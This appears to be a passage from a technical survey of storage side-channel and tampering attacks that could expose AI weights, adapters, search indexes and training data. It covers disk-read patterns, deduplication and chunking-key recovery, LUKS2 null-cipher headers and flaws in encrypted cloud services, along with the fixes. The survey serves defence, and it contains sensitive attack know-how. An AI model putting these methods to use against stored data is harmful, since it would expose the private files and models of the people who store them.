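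Read totals over a longer period might also be informative. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes how fine-tuning leaves a recognisable pattern in how often a model uses each expert. The paper recovered these patterns by sending the model ordinary questions, not by watching a disk. A storage operator who counted expert reads for a month might see a rougher version of the pattern and notice, for example, that a customer had switched to a medical fine-tune.

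### Embedding rows and customer adapters

A model begins by looking up each word fragment in a vocabulary table, also called an embedding table. Each row of the example model's table takes 16,384 bytes, so the row for fragment number 50,000 starts 819,200,000 bytes into the table. If the software read single rows from disk, an operator who saw a read at that position could look up the fragment in Meta's public vocabulary. The operator would need no statistical analysis, because ordinary file encryption leaves the rows in order.

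Servers rarely have a reason to read rows from disk as they need them, since the whole table is only 2.1 GB and fits easily in memory. Even if a server did, the operating system would usually fetch neighbouring data too and keep it all in memory. The storage operator would see only the first use of each row, and couldn't tell which of several neighbouring rows the server had used. Common words would soon stop causing reads, but a rare drug name might still cause one.

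Recommendation systems could be more exposed. Some have tables with a row for every customer or product, which can grow too large for memory. An operator who learned the order of the rows could see which products people were looking at.

Reads of adapters, the small files that hold the changes from fine-tuning, can reveal when each customer uses a model. A company may keep one base model in memory and a separate adapter on disk for each customer. When a customer sends a request, the server reads that customer's adapter. Over a few weeks, the storage operator could learn each customer's working hours, which customers were growing and when one left. Encrypting the file names wouldn't prevent this if the encrypted names stayed the same.

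The operator would still have to work out which customer each file belonged to. An operator with an account on the service could send a request and see which file the server read, but that would identify only the operator's own adapter. For other customers, the operator could look for public events that match the reads, such as a shop's annual sale. Busy customers would be harder to follow because the server would probably keep their adapters in memory. These are inferences from how such a service would work.

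### Search indexes for AI assistants

Many AI assistants look up relevant documents before they answer. They convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then find the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A large index of these embeddings takes a lot of memory. *Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 20 million embeddings of 3 KB each, which need 64 GB of memory, or about 2 GB if most of the index is on disk.

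Of the data-dependent reads discussed here, those from an embedding index are the most likely to expose users to a storage operator. Rathee and colleagues consider an index whose search software runs in hardware-protected memory, which doesn't hide disk reads from the host. A common kind of index links each embedding to others nearby. The search follows these links towards the embeddings closest to the question, so the parts of the disk it reads depend on what the user asked.

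An earlier study, which Rathee and colleagues summarise, found that an observer who sees only which disk pages a search reads can infer which embeddings it used. The assistant usually fetches the matching documents next, which gives the operator a second clue. Onyx hides the index reads with oblivious RAM. On one processor core and one disk, it handled about 70 searches per second with a 12-millisecond delay.

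Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, tested what a server can learn from the results. Their attack, SAGE, needs only to recognise when two searches return the same record. It links records that tend to come back together, and measures the strength of each link as follows:

link strength = searches that returned both records ÷ searches that returned either

SAGE then groups strongly linked records together. These groups are unlabeled at first, so the attacker needs outside knowledge to tell cardiology records from dermatology records. Zhang and colleagues tried giving the attacker either the categories of 1 percent of the records or only an estimate of how common each category was. The table shows how many of the remaining records the attack categorized correctly after 2,000 searches returning 100 records each.

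| Collection | Categories | Knowing 1% of records | Knowing only how common categories are | Always guessing the largest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 4 | 84.3% | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Yahoo questions | 10 | 64.9% | 36.1% | 31.8% |
| Medical exam questions | 21 | 47.0% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Small photographs | 100 | 27.8% | 1.9% | 5.3% |

When the attacker already knew some of the records, the attack also identified the topic of a user's search 87.4 percent of the time for news and 52.5 percent for medical questions. It categorised 80 percent of the news articles correctly after just 100 searches. But without known records, it did worse than simple guessing on the two collections with the most categories.

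SAGE reveals broad topics, not the text of a document or question. The observer in SAGE is the search server, which sees the identifier of every result. A storage operator would first have to use disk reads to work out the results. The study that Rathee and colleagues cite suggests this is possible, but neither their paper nor the one by Zhang and colleagues tests both steps together.

### Training data

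Training software usually reads far more data than fits in memory, so the storage operator can often see which files it uses. If the developer keeps each source of data in a separate folder, two simple divisions reveal the recipe:

share of training data = data read from the folder ÷ data read from all folders

number of passes = data read from the folder ÷ size of the folder

Suppose a developer has 60 TB of tokens in three encrypted folders, and the operator adds up the reads over the whole run:

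| Folder | Size | Data read | Share of training data | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 TB | 45 TB | 67% | 0.9 |
| B | 8 TB | 16 TB | 24% | 2 |
| C | 2 TB | 6 TB | 9% | 3 |

Folder C contains only 3 percent of the stored data but provides 9 percent of the data read during training, so the developer evidently thinks it is worth repeating. If the operator recognised its files from their lengths, a competitor could learn which dataset to buy and how heavily to use it. The operator could also see the developer change the mixture during the run, perhaps to favour better data near the end.

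Some common practices would distort these figures. If the training machines copied the data to their own drives, the storage operator would see one pass no matter how many times the machines used the data. If eight machines each read the same file, the operator might count eight passes. Training software also rereads some data after a crash.

Software normally shuffles the examples, so the order in which it reads them reveals nothing about their contents. The order becomes informative if the software instead chooses examples according to how well the model handles them. Frequent reads of one file could then show that the model was performing poorly on its contents.

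Developers can hide the mixture by combining and shuffling all the sources in advance, including any repeats, and writing the result as equal-sized files that the software reads once in order. In the example, the prepared copy would take 67 TB in addition to the original 60 TB. The operator could still see the total amount of training data, and would learn the mixture if it watched the developer prepare the copy from the separate folders.

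### What the operator has to know first

An operator who doesn't know what is stored where can learn little from a record of disk reads. The table shows what outside knowledge each inference needs and where the observer was in the most similar experiment.

| Reads | Knowledge needed | Closest evidence | Position of the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Each expert's place on disk, and examples of text with the experts it used | Nuriyev and Kulp; Ding and colleagues | Received complete records; shared the processor |
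| Embedding rows | The table's position and the order of its rows | Calculation | None |
| Adapters | Which customer each file belongs to | Inference | None |
| Search indexes | The categories of some records, or how common each category is | Zhang and colleagues; earlier work cited by Rathee and colleagues | Ran the search server; watched disk pages |
| Training data | What each folder contains | Calculation | None |

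With an open model, much of this knowledge is public. The operator can find each expert's position in the published file's header, then run the same model on any text and record which experts it uses. This is harder with a private model because the operator would need a similar model to practise on. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test whether their method transfers between models. Users of an open mixture-of-experts model may therefore be easier to spy on in this way than users of a private one.

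For a search index, the operator may be able to get the documents themselves. If an assistant answers questions from public manuals, anyone can download and categorise the manuals. If the documents are private, a contractor who uploaded 100 of a company's 10,000 files would know the categories of 1 percent, as in Zhang and colleagues' test. The contractor could tell a colluding operator the time of each upload so the operator could find the file on disk.

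The range attack is much harder to transfer. A developer might give each training document a quality score from 1 to 100 and select documents by ranges of scores. To reconstruct the scores with Kellaris and colleagues' method, the operator would need to watch about 100 million random selections, far more than a developer is likely to make. A customer database behind a chatbot could receive that many requests, but only if the chatbot had enough users and they asked for a wide variety of ranges.

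## How deduplication and chunking expose known files

A model's length usually shows which family it belongs to but not which exact weights it contains. Deduplication, which stores identical pieces of data only once, can let the operator identify the weights much more exactly. *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication via Frequency Analysis* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2019) cites field studies in which deduplication saved half the space in ordinary storage and up to 98 percent in backups.

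Encryption normally interferes with deduplication. If two companies encrypt the example model under different keys, the encrypted copies have nothing in common, so the storage service has to keep both. Searching them for repeated pieces doesn't help, because encrypted data looks random. Some designs solve this by deriving the key from the data, so that everyone who encrypts the same data gets the same result. Others find duplicates on the customer's machine before encrypting anything with the customer's own key. Both designs save space, but they can also let the operator check whether a customer has stored a file that the operator already has.

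### Keys derived from the contents

Convergent encryption works on pieces of a file called chunks. The customer's software computes a hash of each chunk, which is a short code that depends on every byte, and uses the hash as the key:

key = H(chunk)

stored chunk = E(key, chunk)

The encryption uses no randomness, so two customers with the same chunk upload the same encrypted bytes and the service keeps one copy. Each customer also keeps a list of chunk keys, encrypted under a personal key. Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart named the general method message-locked encryption. Several services had already adopted it, although nobody had clearly defined what security it should provide.

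Convergent encryption can't hide a file that the operator already has. To test for one, the operator hashes a chunk of the suspected file, encrypts the chunk using that hash as the key, and looks for the same bytes in storage. For the example model, this would take about two and a half minutes at 1 GB/s, and one run would check every customer. A snapshot observer would learn that some customer had the model, while an operator who watched the uploads would also learn which customer.

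The test also works on files that are only partly secret. If the operator knows everything in a chunk except a four-digit code, it can try all 10,000 possibilities. Message-locked encryption therefore protects only chunks that nobody can guess. Private weights easily meet that condition, but a short form letter with one blank may not.

DupLESS, a later system that Li and colleagues describe, adds a separate key server. The server mixes its own secret into each key and limits how many keys a customer can request. An operator without access to the key server can no longer run the test alone, and the limit slows attempts to guess a code. But a colluding customer could still request the keys for a few chunks of a public model, which would be enough to check whether anyone else had stored it.

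### Counting encrypted chunks

Even with a key server, identical chunks remain identical after encryption, so an operator can count how often each one appears. Li and colleagues tested what an attacker could learn from those counts. Their attacker had an old, unencrypted backup and watched the encrypted chunks of a newer backup arrive in order, before the service removed duplicates. The attacker then tried to match each encrypted chunk to a chunk in the old backup.

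The simplest method is to rank the encrypted and readable chunks separately by frequency and match them by rank, starting with the most common of each. This almost always failed, because many chunks appear equally often and a few edits can change the ranking of many chunks.

The researchers did much better by using the order of the chunks, which tends to survive from one backup to the next:

1. Pair the most common encrypted chunk with the most common readable chunk.
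2. Look at the chunks that come just before and just after each of the two, and pair the most frequent neighbours.
3. Repeat with every new pair until no more turn up.

When chunks vary in length, the attacker can also require the two chunks in a pair to be about the same length. The table shows how many of the distinct encrypted chunks each method matched correctly using the most recent earlier backup.

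| Data | Frequency alone | With neighbours | With neighbours and lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home folders of six users, monthly backups | At most 0.0001% | 23.2% | 33.6% |
| An Ubuntu disk with simulated edits | At most 0.02% | 9.4% | 16.6% |
| 156 students' virtual machines, weekly backups | At most 0.005% | 14.5% | 14.5% (all chunks the same length) |

The attacker didn't always need a stolen backup. The simulated Ubuntu backups started from a public download, and with only that download, the best method matched 18.8 percent of the first backup and 12.7 percent of the tenth. The attack did much worse on the virtual machines when the old backup predated a busy part of term. With any of the first eight weekly backups, it matched less than 0.005 percent of the final one.

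The attacker learns from a match where a chunk it already has appears in the new backup, but can't learn anything the customer has written since. Li and colleagues reduced the rate for home folders to 0.23 percent by deriving each key from a group of neighbouring chunks, so that the same chunk could encrypt in several ways, and by shuffling the chunks before uploading them. The two changes reduced the storage savings by at most 3.6 percent.

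Nobody appears to have tried this attack on models. Chunks of weights rarely repeat within one model, so the operator would find few repeats to count in a single customer's files. In a store that many customers share, the most common chunks might well come from a popular base model, and the operator could start from those and follow neighbouring chunks through the rest of the file.

### Cutting a file according to its contents

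Backup programs such as Borg, Restic and Tarsnap avoid shared keys. Borg, for example, labels each chunk with a code that depends on both the contents and a secret key, according to BorgBackup. This lets it find duplicates among one customer's files without letting the operator compute the labels for a public file. The labels don't hide the chunk lengths, however.

If a program cut files into pieces of fixed length, inserting one byte at the start would move every later cut and make every piece look new. Content-defined chunking avoids this by letting the data determine where the cuts fall:

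1. Take a small window of bytes, 64 of them in Restic's case.
2. Compute a number from the bytes in the window.
3. If the number meets a fixed condition, such as ending in 21 binary zeros, cut the file there.
4. Move the window along by one byte and repeat.

The calculation is a rolling hash, so the program can update the number as one byte enters the window and another leaves, without starting again. restic's *Foundation* (2015) explains that this makes the calculation fast enough to run at every position. Programs also set a minimum and maximum chunk length.

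For a small example, take a file of decimal digits and a window of three. The program adds up the three digits and cuts whenever the sum is a multiple of 7. The first line below contains the opening digits of π, the second has an extra 0 at the start, and the third contains the opening digits of another constant, e:

```
3141592653 | 5897932 | 384626       lengths 10, 7, 6
03141592653 | 5897932 | 384626      lengths 11, 7, 6
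27182818284 | 590 | 4523536 | 02    lengths 11, 3, 7, 2
```

The extra 0 changes only the first chunk, so the program would need to upload only that one again. But an operator could use the chunk lengths to tell the files on the first and third lines apart, even though both are 23 digits long and encrypted. An operator who suspected that a customer had the digits of π could run the same program on those digits and look for the lengths 10, 7 and 6.

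Real chunks are larger and their lengths more distinctive. In *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking*, Alexeev, Percival and Zhang (2025) estimate that one chunk length carries 16 or 17 bits of information in Tarsnap, where chunks average about 64 KB, and about 21 bits in Borg and Restic, where chunks are about 2 MB. At 21 bits each, seven chunk lengths would be enough to pick one file out of more candidates than anyone could store. The researchers also chunked 10,000 songs with Tarsnap. The first two chunk lengths always identified the album and usually the song, though on a few albums every file began with the same cover picture.

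### Recovering the secret chunking key

The designers of these programs knew about this weakness, so they made the cuts depend on a secret that differs for each customer. Without the secret, an operator can't work out where a public file would be cut. In 2025, two teams working independently showed how to recover it. (The secret controls only the cuts. Neither team could decrypt the stored data, but once the operator has this chunking key, it can look for known files again.)

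Restic's secret is a polynomial, which it uses much like a number to divide by. The program treats the 512 bits in its window as one long number, divides it by the secret, and cuts if the remainder ends in 21 zeros. The remainder has 53 binary digits, so at every ordinary cut the attacker knows 21 of them and is missing 32. If the attacker also knows the file, it can try all 2³² possible remainders, about 4.3 billion. It subtracts each one from the number in the window and checks whether the result has a divisor of the right size. Alexeev and colleagues calculate that two more cuts are enough to eliminate the wrong answers.

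In *Breaking and Fixing Content-Defined Chunking*, Truong, Merz and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the guessing by using more data. With about 490 cuts, they can find the polynomial using ordinary linear algebra. They recovered keys from the chunking methods of five backup programs (Borg, Bupstash, Duplicacy, Restic and Tarsnap) and built attacks on the complete programs for Borg, Restic and Tarsnap. Some attacks need only a file that the operator already knows is in the backup, while others need the customer to back up a file the attacker chose.

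The table gives the requirements that Alexeev and colleagues found for three of the programs.

| Program | What has to be in the backup | Chunks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restic | Any file the attacker knows | 3 |
| Borg, compression off | Any varied data the attacker knows | 391 |
| Borg, compression on | 255 planted files, each using only two byte values | 512 |
| Tarsnap | 255 planted files, each using only two byte values | 510 |

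Borg combines values from a table of 256 entries of 32 bits each. If every entry is secret, there are 8,192 unknown bits. Each cut gives 21 simple equations, so 391 cuts are enough to solve for all the bits. The older Borg design is weaker because it mixes one secret value into a fixed table.

Tarsnap is harder to attack. It uses a secret prime, multiplier and table to decide where to cut files, and the researchers found no attack that works with an arbitrary known file. An attacker who can plant files needs a search that takes a few hundred hours of processor time, or less than an hour on a few hundred cores.

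#### Compression

Backup programs usually compress each chunk before encrypting it, so the operator sees only the compressed length. Chunks of different lengths can compress to the same length, so the attacker has to try every possible original length. In the Borg attack with known files, the attacker would have to guess correctly for about 390 chunks at once, which is hopeless, so the attack on compressed backups needs planted files. Compression protects Restic much less because the attacker needs only three chunks.

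Compression also does less to hide the true length of data that barely shrinks. Alexeev and colleagues point out that the compressed length of music or video almost always reveals the original length. Weights stored in two-byte formats probably behave similarly under LZ4, Borg's fast default compressor, although neither team tested them.

Compression sometimes reveals data that the uncompressed lengths would hide. Alexeev and colleagues consider a customer who pastes the results of a DNA test into a standard copy of the human genome. The operator already knows nearly the whole file and wants only the few letters that differ. In one example, a chunk compresses to 7,051 bytes if a certain letter is A or T and 7,050 if it is C or G. The researchers estimate, very crudely, that an operator with the chunking key could learn 20 percent of the information in a file from the testing company 23andMe,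 mostly because some letters change where the file is cut into chunks.

An attacker who controls the text around a secret can learn it faster. Suppose the customer answers a yes-or-no question on a form the attacker wrote. With the chunking key, the attacker can choose the text after the answer so that a chunk boundary falls in a different place for "yes" than for "no". In Borg or Restic, this takes about 8 KB of text on average.

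### How Tarsnap and Borg responded

Tarsnap released version 1.0.41 in March 2025, on the day its author announced the attack. According to Tarsnap's *Online backups for the truly paranoid*, the program now pads chunks using Padmé and no longer cuts at the simple repeating patterns used in the planted files. In *Chunking attacks on Tarsnap (and others)*, Percival (2025) told customers that their secrets were almost certainly safe even before the update, because an attacker would have had to plant unusual files that stand out on the server. He sees no practical attack on the new version but has no proof that none exists.

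Padding works mainly by protecting the chunking key. For a typical Tarsnap chunk, Padmé rounds the length up to a multiple of 2,048 bytes, which removes 11 of the roughly 16 bits of information in the length and leaves about five. An operator who learned the key could therefore still identify a file from a few dozen chunks, and the example model would have about two million. Truong and colleagues found that padding stopped their attacks in practice, but their security proof doesn't cover padding.

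Borg's `obfuscate` option, released in 2022, adds a random amount of padding to each chunk. In *CDC issues reported 2025* (2025), BorgBackup's developers recommended it to people with reason to fear a capable attacker. They decided against big changes to the chunking in the stable versions because cutting files in new places would produce chunks that don't match the old ones, which could double the space needed. They also pointed out that better chunking can't disguise small files, which Borg stores as single chunks.

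Since then, the developers have added three methods to Borg's development version that follow the design Truong and colleagues proposed. The design puts a real cipher between the rolling hash and the decision to cut:

1. Compute a keyed rolling hash of the window.
2. Encrypt the result with AES under a second secret key.
3. Cut if the encrypted result ends in enough zeros.

Someone without the keys can't distinguish the chunk boundaries from random ones, even after planting files, except that identical windows of data always lead to the same decision about whether to cut. The program needs this consistency to find duplicates.

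In tests described in BorgBackup's *Chunkers*, the recommended secure method processed 713 MB per second on one processor core, compared with 1,324 MB for the fastest ordinary method. At those speeds, the example model would take 198 seconds instead of 107, which is a small delay for a backup.

Size is a bigger problem, because the proof weakens as one key processes more data. BorgBackup estimates that the proof remains meaningful up to tens of gibibytes, and the example model is 131 GiB. No attack is known beyond that limit, but the owner of a large model has to rely on the design being sound in practice. A longer hash would extend the proof to more data but roughly double the computation needed for hashing.

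The secure method also doesn't stop deduplication from revealing known files. An attacker who can persuade a customer to back up a particular file can watch how much new data arrives. If almost none does, the customer had already backed it up. Percival points out that anyone able to plant the files for the Tarsnap attack could have used this easier test instead.

### Public models and datasets as known files

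None of these experiments used AI models, but public models are almost ideal targets for the attacks because they are large, anyone can download them, and companies store exact copies.

Suppose a developer uses Restic to back up an open base model and a folder of training data. The operator sees about 141 GB arrive, guesses that it is the example model or one of its relatives, and tries each of them as the known file. The right one gives the operator the chunking key, which it can then use to search the rest of the backup for public datasets. Backup programs may pack several chunks into one stored file, which makes the chunk boundaries harder to see, and Restic's compression adds some uncertainty.

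The chunk lengths would also distinguish models of the same size, such as the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Their weights differ, so a chunking program would cut them in different places.

A fine-tuned model shares long stretches of data with its base model only if the developer left some layers unchanged. The backup program would store those layers once, and the operator could tell from the amount of new data how much of the fine-tuned model was a copy of the base.

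Deduplication finds almost no matching chunks if even a small share of the weights changes across the whole model. A 64 KB chunk holds 32,768 two-byte weights, so if just 1 percent of the weights changed, practically every chunk would contain a change. But restic places each cut between chunks using a window of only about 32 weights. If the changes fall at random, the chance that none of those weights has changed is 0.99³², or 72 percent. An operator with the chunking key could therefore recognise the base model from the surviving cuts, even though hardly any chunks matched. After a longer fine-tune that left 92 percent of the weights unchanged, about 7 percent of the cuts would survive. The original Borg method uses a window of 4,095 bytes, or about 2,000 weights, so almost no cuts would survive in either case.

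Datasets are easier to recognise in some ways, because developers often keep the original downloads unchanged. Joining them into one large file hides the separate file lengths but not the chunk lengths, which depend on the contents rather than on where each download begins. Shuffling works better if the developer mixes documents of a few kilobytes each from several sources, because every chunk then contains a new combination and the chunk lengths no longer match those of the original downloads.

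A simple defence for weights is to split the files into equal-sized chunks. Fine-tuning normally changes values without inserting data, so Borg's fixed-size option would find unchanged layers about as well as content-defined chunking does. With compression turned off, every chunk except the last in each file would have the same length. Deduplication would work less well if the developer lengthened a file's header or added rows to the vocabulary table, because the rest of that file would shift.

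### How Hugging Face stores models

Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, uses content-defined chunking. According to the *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, chunks are 8 to 128 KB long, with a target of 64 KB, and the system looks for duplicates across all users and repositories. At 64 KB per chunk, the example model has about 2.2 million chunks.

Xet doesn't use encryption to hide files from its operator, Hugging Face. *XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft technical standard for the protocol, lists every step of an upload. The client cuts the file into chunks, looks for duplicates, compresses the new chunks and sends them. The protocol has no encryption step of its own, and the table of constants that determines the cuts is public. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* describes encryption on the disks and in transit but doesn't mention any key that only the customer holds. Hugging Face can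 therefore read the files without any of the attacks above.

Xet tries to protect users from each other. When a user's software checks whether a chunk exists, the server returns a list of nearby chunks with their hashes disguised by a key, so the software can recognise only chunks it already has. The reply still reveals that somebody has stored the chunk, though not who.

Checking whether a chunk is already stored could expose short, predictable files. The software can always check the first chunk of a file, and a file under 8 KB has only one. In principle, someone could guess the full contents of a private file and check whether it exists, much like the guessing attack on convergent encryption. Guessing a private model's weights this way would be impossible. Denis recommends limiting the number of requests and suggests that services could leave highly sensitive chunks out of the shared index.

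A developer who doesn't want Hugging Face to read a model can encrypt it before uploading, but loses the storage savings from deduplication. The example model and ten fine-tunes that each change the last four layers need about 210 GB with deduplication, and 1,552 GB if the developer encrypts each one separately. The developer could avoid most of the extra storage by uploading the base once and then encrypting and uploading only the changed layers, though Hugging Face could tell from the file lengths how much of the model had changed.

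Encrypting only selected tensors with CryptoTensors would be a poor compromise. If the owner uploaded such a file to Xet, routine deduplication would match the unencrypted chunks to copies already in storage and link the new file to them, which would identify the base model without anyone looking for it.

### A private model with no public relatives

If a company trains a model from scratch and never publishes it, the operator has no known copy to compare with the stored files. The chunk lengths alone can't reveal the weights because they contain too little information. Borg would cut the example model into about 67,000 chunks. At 21 bits per chunk, the lengths would contain about 177 KB of information, roughly a millionth of the model's size.

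The operator would still see the total size and the amount of new data in each backup, and could use these to tell roughly whether the company had changed a few layers or changed weights throughout the model.

If a copy of the model later leaked onto the internet, an operator with the chunking key could cut the copy in the same way and compare its chunk lengths with those of old backups. A match would show which customer had owned the model and when it was first backed up. With Borg's secure chunking, the operator would have to steal the key to make this comparison.

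## Attacks by an operator who alters the stored data

An operator who changes the stored data can sometimes read private weights that an operator who only watches can't. Encryption protects the contents of files, but software also relies on smaller records stored beside them, such as those listing the cipher to use, the owner of each key and the latest version of each file. If the software doesn't check who wrote those records, the operator can edit them.

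### A disk header that turns encryption off

The header of LUKS2, the newer LUKS disk format, names the cipher and holds one or more keyslots. Each keyslot contains a copy of the volume key, which decrypts the data, and a password or token protects that copy. A checksum detects accidental damage to the header, but anyone who alters the header can compute a new checksum.

*Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in October 2025, describes how a malicious host can use this header to read what a confidential virtual machine saves. LUKS2 accepts a null cipher, which ignores its key and returns the data unchanged. If the host alters the header to select this cipher, the virtual machine opens the disk without an error and writes its secrets there unencrypted. The host can also put its own data on the disk beforehand, and the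 virtual machine will accept it as genuine.

If the host puts the null cipher in a keyslot, the disk opens with any passphrase, so the host needs no information about the victim's keys. If the host uses it only for the data, the keyslot still works normally, and the host needs the header of a disk made with the victim's passphrase. A host that stores the victim's disk already has such a header.

Changing the cipher exposes only what the virtual machine writes afterward. The null cipher would return data saved earlier under the real key still encrypted, so the virtual machine would load gibberish instead of a model. But suppose a server fetches an encrypted copy of the example model, decrypts it in protected memory and saves the result to its own disk so that it can restart faster. With an altered header, the host could read all 141 GB.

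Trail of Bits found the flaw in eight systems, from Cosmian, Flashbots, Oasis, Edgeless Systems, dstack, Fortanix, Secret Network and the Confidential Containers project. It lists private AI inference as a typical use of such systems. In dstack, the exposed secrets included the keys to private network connections, according to *CVE-2025-59054* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

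The attack requires write access to the disk, and Trail of Bits had seen no sign that anyone had used the attack. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025) rates the flaw in Edgeless Systems' product, Constellation, as medium severity, which reflects the high privileges the attacker needs. But a confidential virtual machine is supposed to keep out a host with exactly those privileges.

#### The maintainers' reply and the fixes

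The maintainers of cryptsetup, the program that manages LUKS disks, told Trail of Bits that LUKS isn't meant to protect integrity in this setting. They also wanted to keep null ciphers for compatibility with older disks. According to the notes for cryptsetup 2.8.1, people sometimes use a null cipher to create an empty container that they will encrypt later.

Version 2.8.1 partly fixes the problem by refusing to open a keyslot that uses a null cipher unless the passphrase is empty. The developers had made a similar change for LUKS disks years earlier. The notes for Cryptsetup 1.6.8 describe the same danger, in which an attacker fakes a header with a null cipher and the user opens an unencrypted disk without noticing. Version 2.8.1 still accepts a null cipher for the data itself, so a host with a copy of a genuine header can carry out the attack on a system that doesn't check the header.

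Trail of Bits dates the 2.8.1 release to 19 October 2025, but the Linux distributor SUSE had packaged it by 21 August, according to SUSE's *Package Release Info*. INCIBE published the dstack record, which names a fixed version, on 12 September. So at least some of the fixes were available weeks before the public disclosure on 30 October.

To close the hole completely, the virtual machine has to check the header before using it. It must first copy the header into protected memory and open the disk with that copy, because the host could otherwise swap the header between the check and the use. Trail of Bits describes three ways to check it:

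- Authenticate the header with a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can produce. Trail of Bits prefers this method because it detects any change. Flashbots and Fortanix adopted it.
- Read the header and reject any settings that aren't on an approved list. This works with existing disks, and five of the other projects chose it.
- Include the header's settings in the attestation evidence, so that a remote key server can refuse to release the key if they are wrong.

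The Confidential Containers team told Trail of Bits that the affected code was not in production use and that it would take the findings into account as it finished the feature.

Ordinary attestation doesn't cover the disk. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, points out that the basic launch measurement on AMD's confidential virtual machines leaves out the operating system and the files on the main disk. A customer could therefore receive valid attestation evidence from a machine that is about to write its secrets to an unencrypted disk.

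#### An earlier warning

In *Unsigned header allows attacker to choose vulnerable AES implementation*, Wichelmann, Wilke and Eisenbarth of the University of Lübeck had already warned the cryptsetup developers that a host could change the unsigned header to make Linux use an old software version of the AES cipher. This version looks up values in tables, and the entries it reads depend on the key. A host can work out which entries the virtual machine used by watching the processor's cache, a small store of recently used memory. The disk would still work correctly, though more slowly, so the owner would probably not notice.

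*SEV-Step* (2023) carried out this attack on a virtual machine protected by AMD's hardware and recovered the volume key from a single recording of the cache. This is worse for a model's owner than the null cipher, because the volume key also decrypts everything already on the disk.

Wichelmann and colleagues considered removing the vulnerable software from Linux, but a host could choose another weak cipher from the many that Linux includes. Decryption would fail, but the attempt might still reveal enough to reconstruct the key. They asked for a way to verify the header instead. Verifying the header would also have stopped the null cipher attack on the affected systems.

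### Encrypted cloud storage with a malicious server

Services that advertise end-to-end encryption promise that only the user can decrypt the files, but many store the user's keys on the server in encrypted form so that the user can log in from any device with just a password. *End-to-End Encrypted Cloud Storage in the Wild* (Hofmann and Truong, 2024) studied what the server could do with those keys at five services with more than 22 million customers between them, and found severe flaws in all but Tresorit.

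| Service | What a malicious server could do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sync | Replace a user's key and decrypt later uploads, learn the passwords in sharing links, add folders | Fixed the links and promised other fixes |
| pCloud | Replace keys, add files, remove parts of files | No reply to the researchers by September 2024 |
| Icedrive | Alter, shorten or rearrange files, swap their names | Declined to fix the flaws |
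| Seafile | Weaken the protection of a user's password, alter or rearrange files | Dropped the weakest protocol versions, but still doesn't protect integrity |
| Tresorit | Give users a false key when they share a folder, alter file details | Planned a key check for 2025 |

Sync encrypts part of each user's key material with the user's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message but not to decrypt one. The server can't decrypt this material, but it can encrypt a key of its own with that public key and substitute it. The user's software can't detect the substitution, so it uses the server's key for all later uploads. If a developer backed up model checkpoints to Sync, the server could decrypt each new checkpoint, although the old ones would stay secret.

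A Seafile server could make the user's software switch to the oldest version of the protocol. The software would then send a value for checking the password, and testing a guess against that value takes only three quick calculations. Hofmann and Truong note that ordinary hardware can do more than 10 billion of these calculations a second. At that speed, trying every password of eight lowercase letters takes about a minute.

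#### Changing files without reading them

Icedrive and Seafile encrypted files with CBC, which doesn't detect changes. If the operator flips bits in one 16-byte block of an encrypted file, that block decrypts to garbage, and the bits in the same positions flip in the next block. An operator who knows the next block's original text can therefore replace it with 16 bytes of their choice.

This might be a practical way to tamper with a public dataset, because the operator knows the text and a developer is unlikely to notice sixteen garbled characters among terabytes. Weights would be harder to alter usefully. Each garbled block holds eight two-byte weights, and a random value in the BF16 format has about an even chance of having a magnitude of 1 or more, while trained weights are usually far smaller. The change would therefore probably break the model rather than make it behave as the operator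 wants. Hofmann and Truong tested the services with ordinary files, so both examples are inferences.

Swapping file names is a simpler attack. Only Tresorit, among the services, tied a file's name and location to its contents. With the others, a server could swap the names of two checkpoints, and the developer would load the wrong one even though both decrypted correctly. Hofmann and Truong suggest giving each file a permanent identifier and including it in the integrity check for the name, location and contents.

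#### What the companies changed

Sync later said that it had stopped the sharing links from leaking passwords and was "fast-tracking" the other fixes, according to SC Media's *Researchers discover flaws in 5 end-to-end encrypted cloud services*. Seafile's *Security Questions* now lists only two supported versions of its protocol, and the oldest version is not one of them. It also warns that file names and sizes are readable and that the server's administrator can partially change files without the user's software detecting it. Since version 12, the administrator has been able to choose a stronger defence against password guessing, but one who wanted to read users' files would have little reason to do so. The default is still 1,000 rounds of calculation, while Seafile cites a recommendation of 600,000.

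In Tresorit's *Addressing the state of end-to-end encrypted cloud storage*, chief executive Istvan Hartung disputes that the industry is "broken" but accepts that a server could tamper with file details. Tresorit stores each file's size twice, in a protected copy and a readable one. It originally didn't store the true sizes on its servers, but customers complained when their storage allowance shrank by more than the size of the files they had uploaded. Any service that pads files to hide their lengths could face the same complaint.

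Newer services have repeated some of these mistakes. Teague and Mirzaei (2025), in *Security Analysis of Chain-FS service*, examined a company that told customers they didn't need to trust it. When a user shared a file, the software sent the server both the file's password and the new sharing password. The company refused to discuss fixes with Teague and Mirzaei and said they had examined only a pilot version.

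### Adding data to change the length of a backup

An attacker can also change stored data without access to the disk, by sending the victim something that the victim's software will save. Fábrega, Ortega Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Injection Attacks Against End-to-End Encrypted Applications*, tested this on encrypted WhatsApp backups. Their attacker could message the victim and had broken into the victim's Google or Apple account, which gave access to the encrypted backups but not the key. The attacker could learn about messages from other people by watching how the length of the backup changed.

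The researchers found three causes:

- **Deduplication.** WhatsApp stores one copy of each attachment, however many people send it, so the attacker can test for a file by sending it and watching how much the backup grows, as with Borg and Tarsnap.
- **Compression.** WhatsApp compresses its message database before encrypting it. A message that repeats text already in the database takes up less space, so the attacker can test guesses about what the victim has received.
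- **Indexing.** WhatsApp keeps a search index of the words in all conversations. The size of the index depends on how the attacker's words and other people's words fit together in it, so it leaks information even with the other two features turned off.

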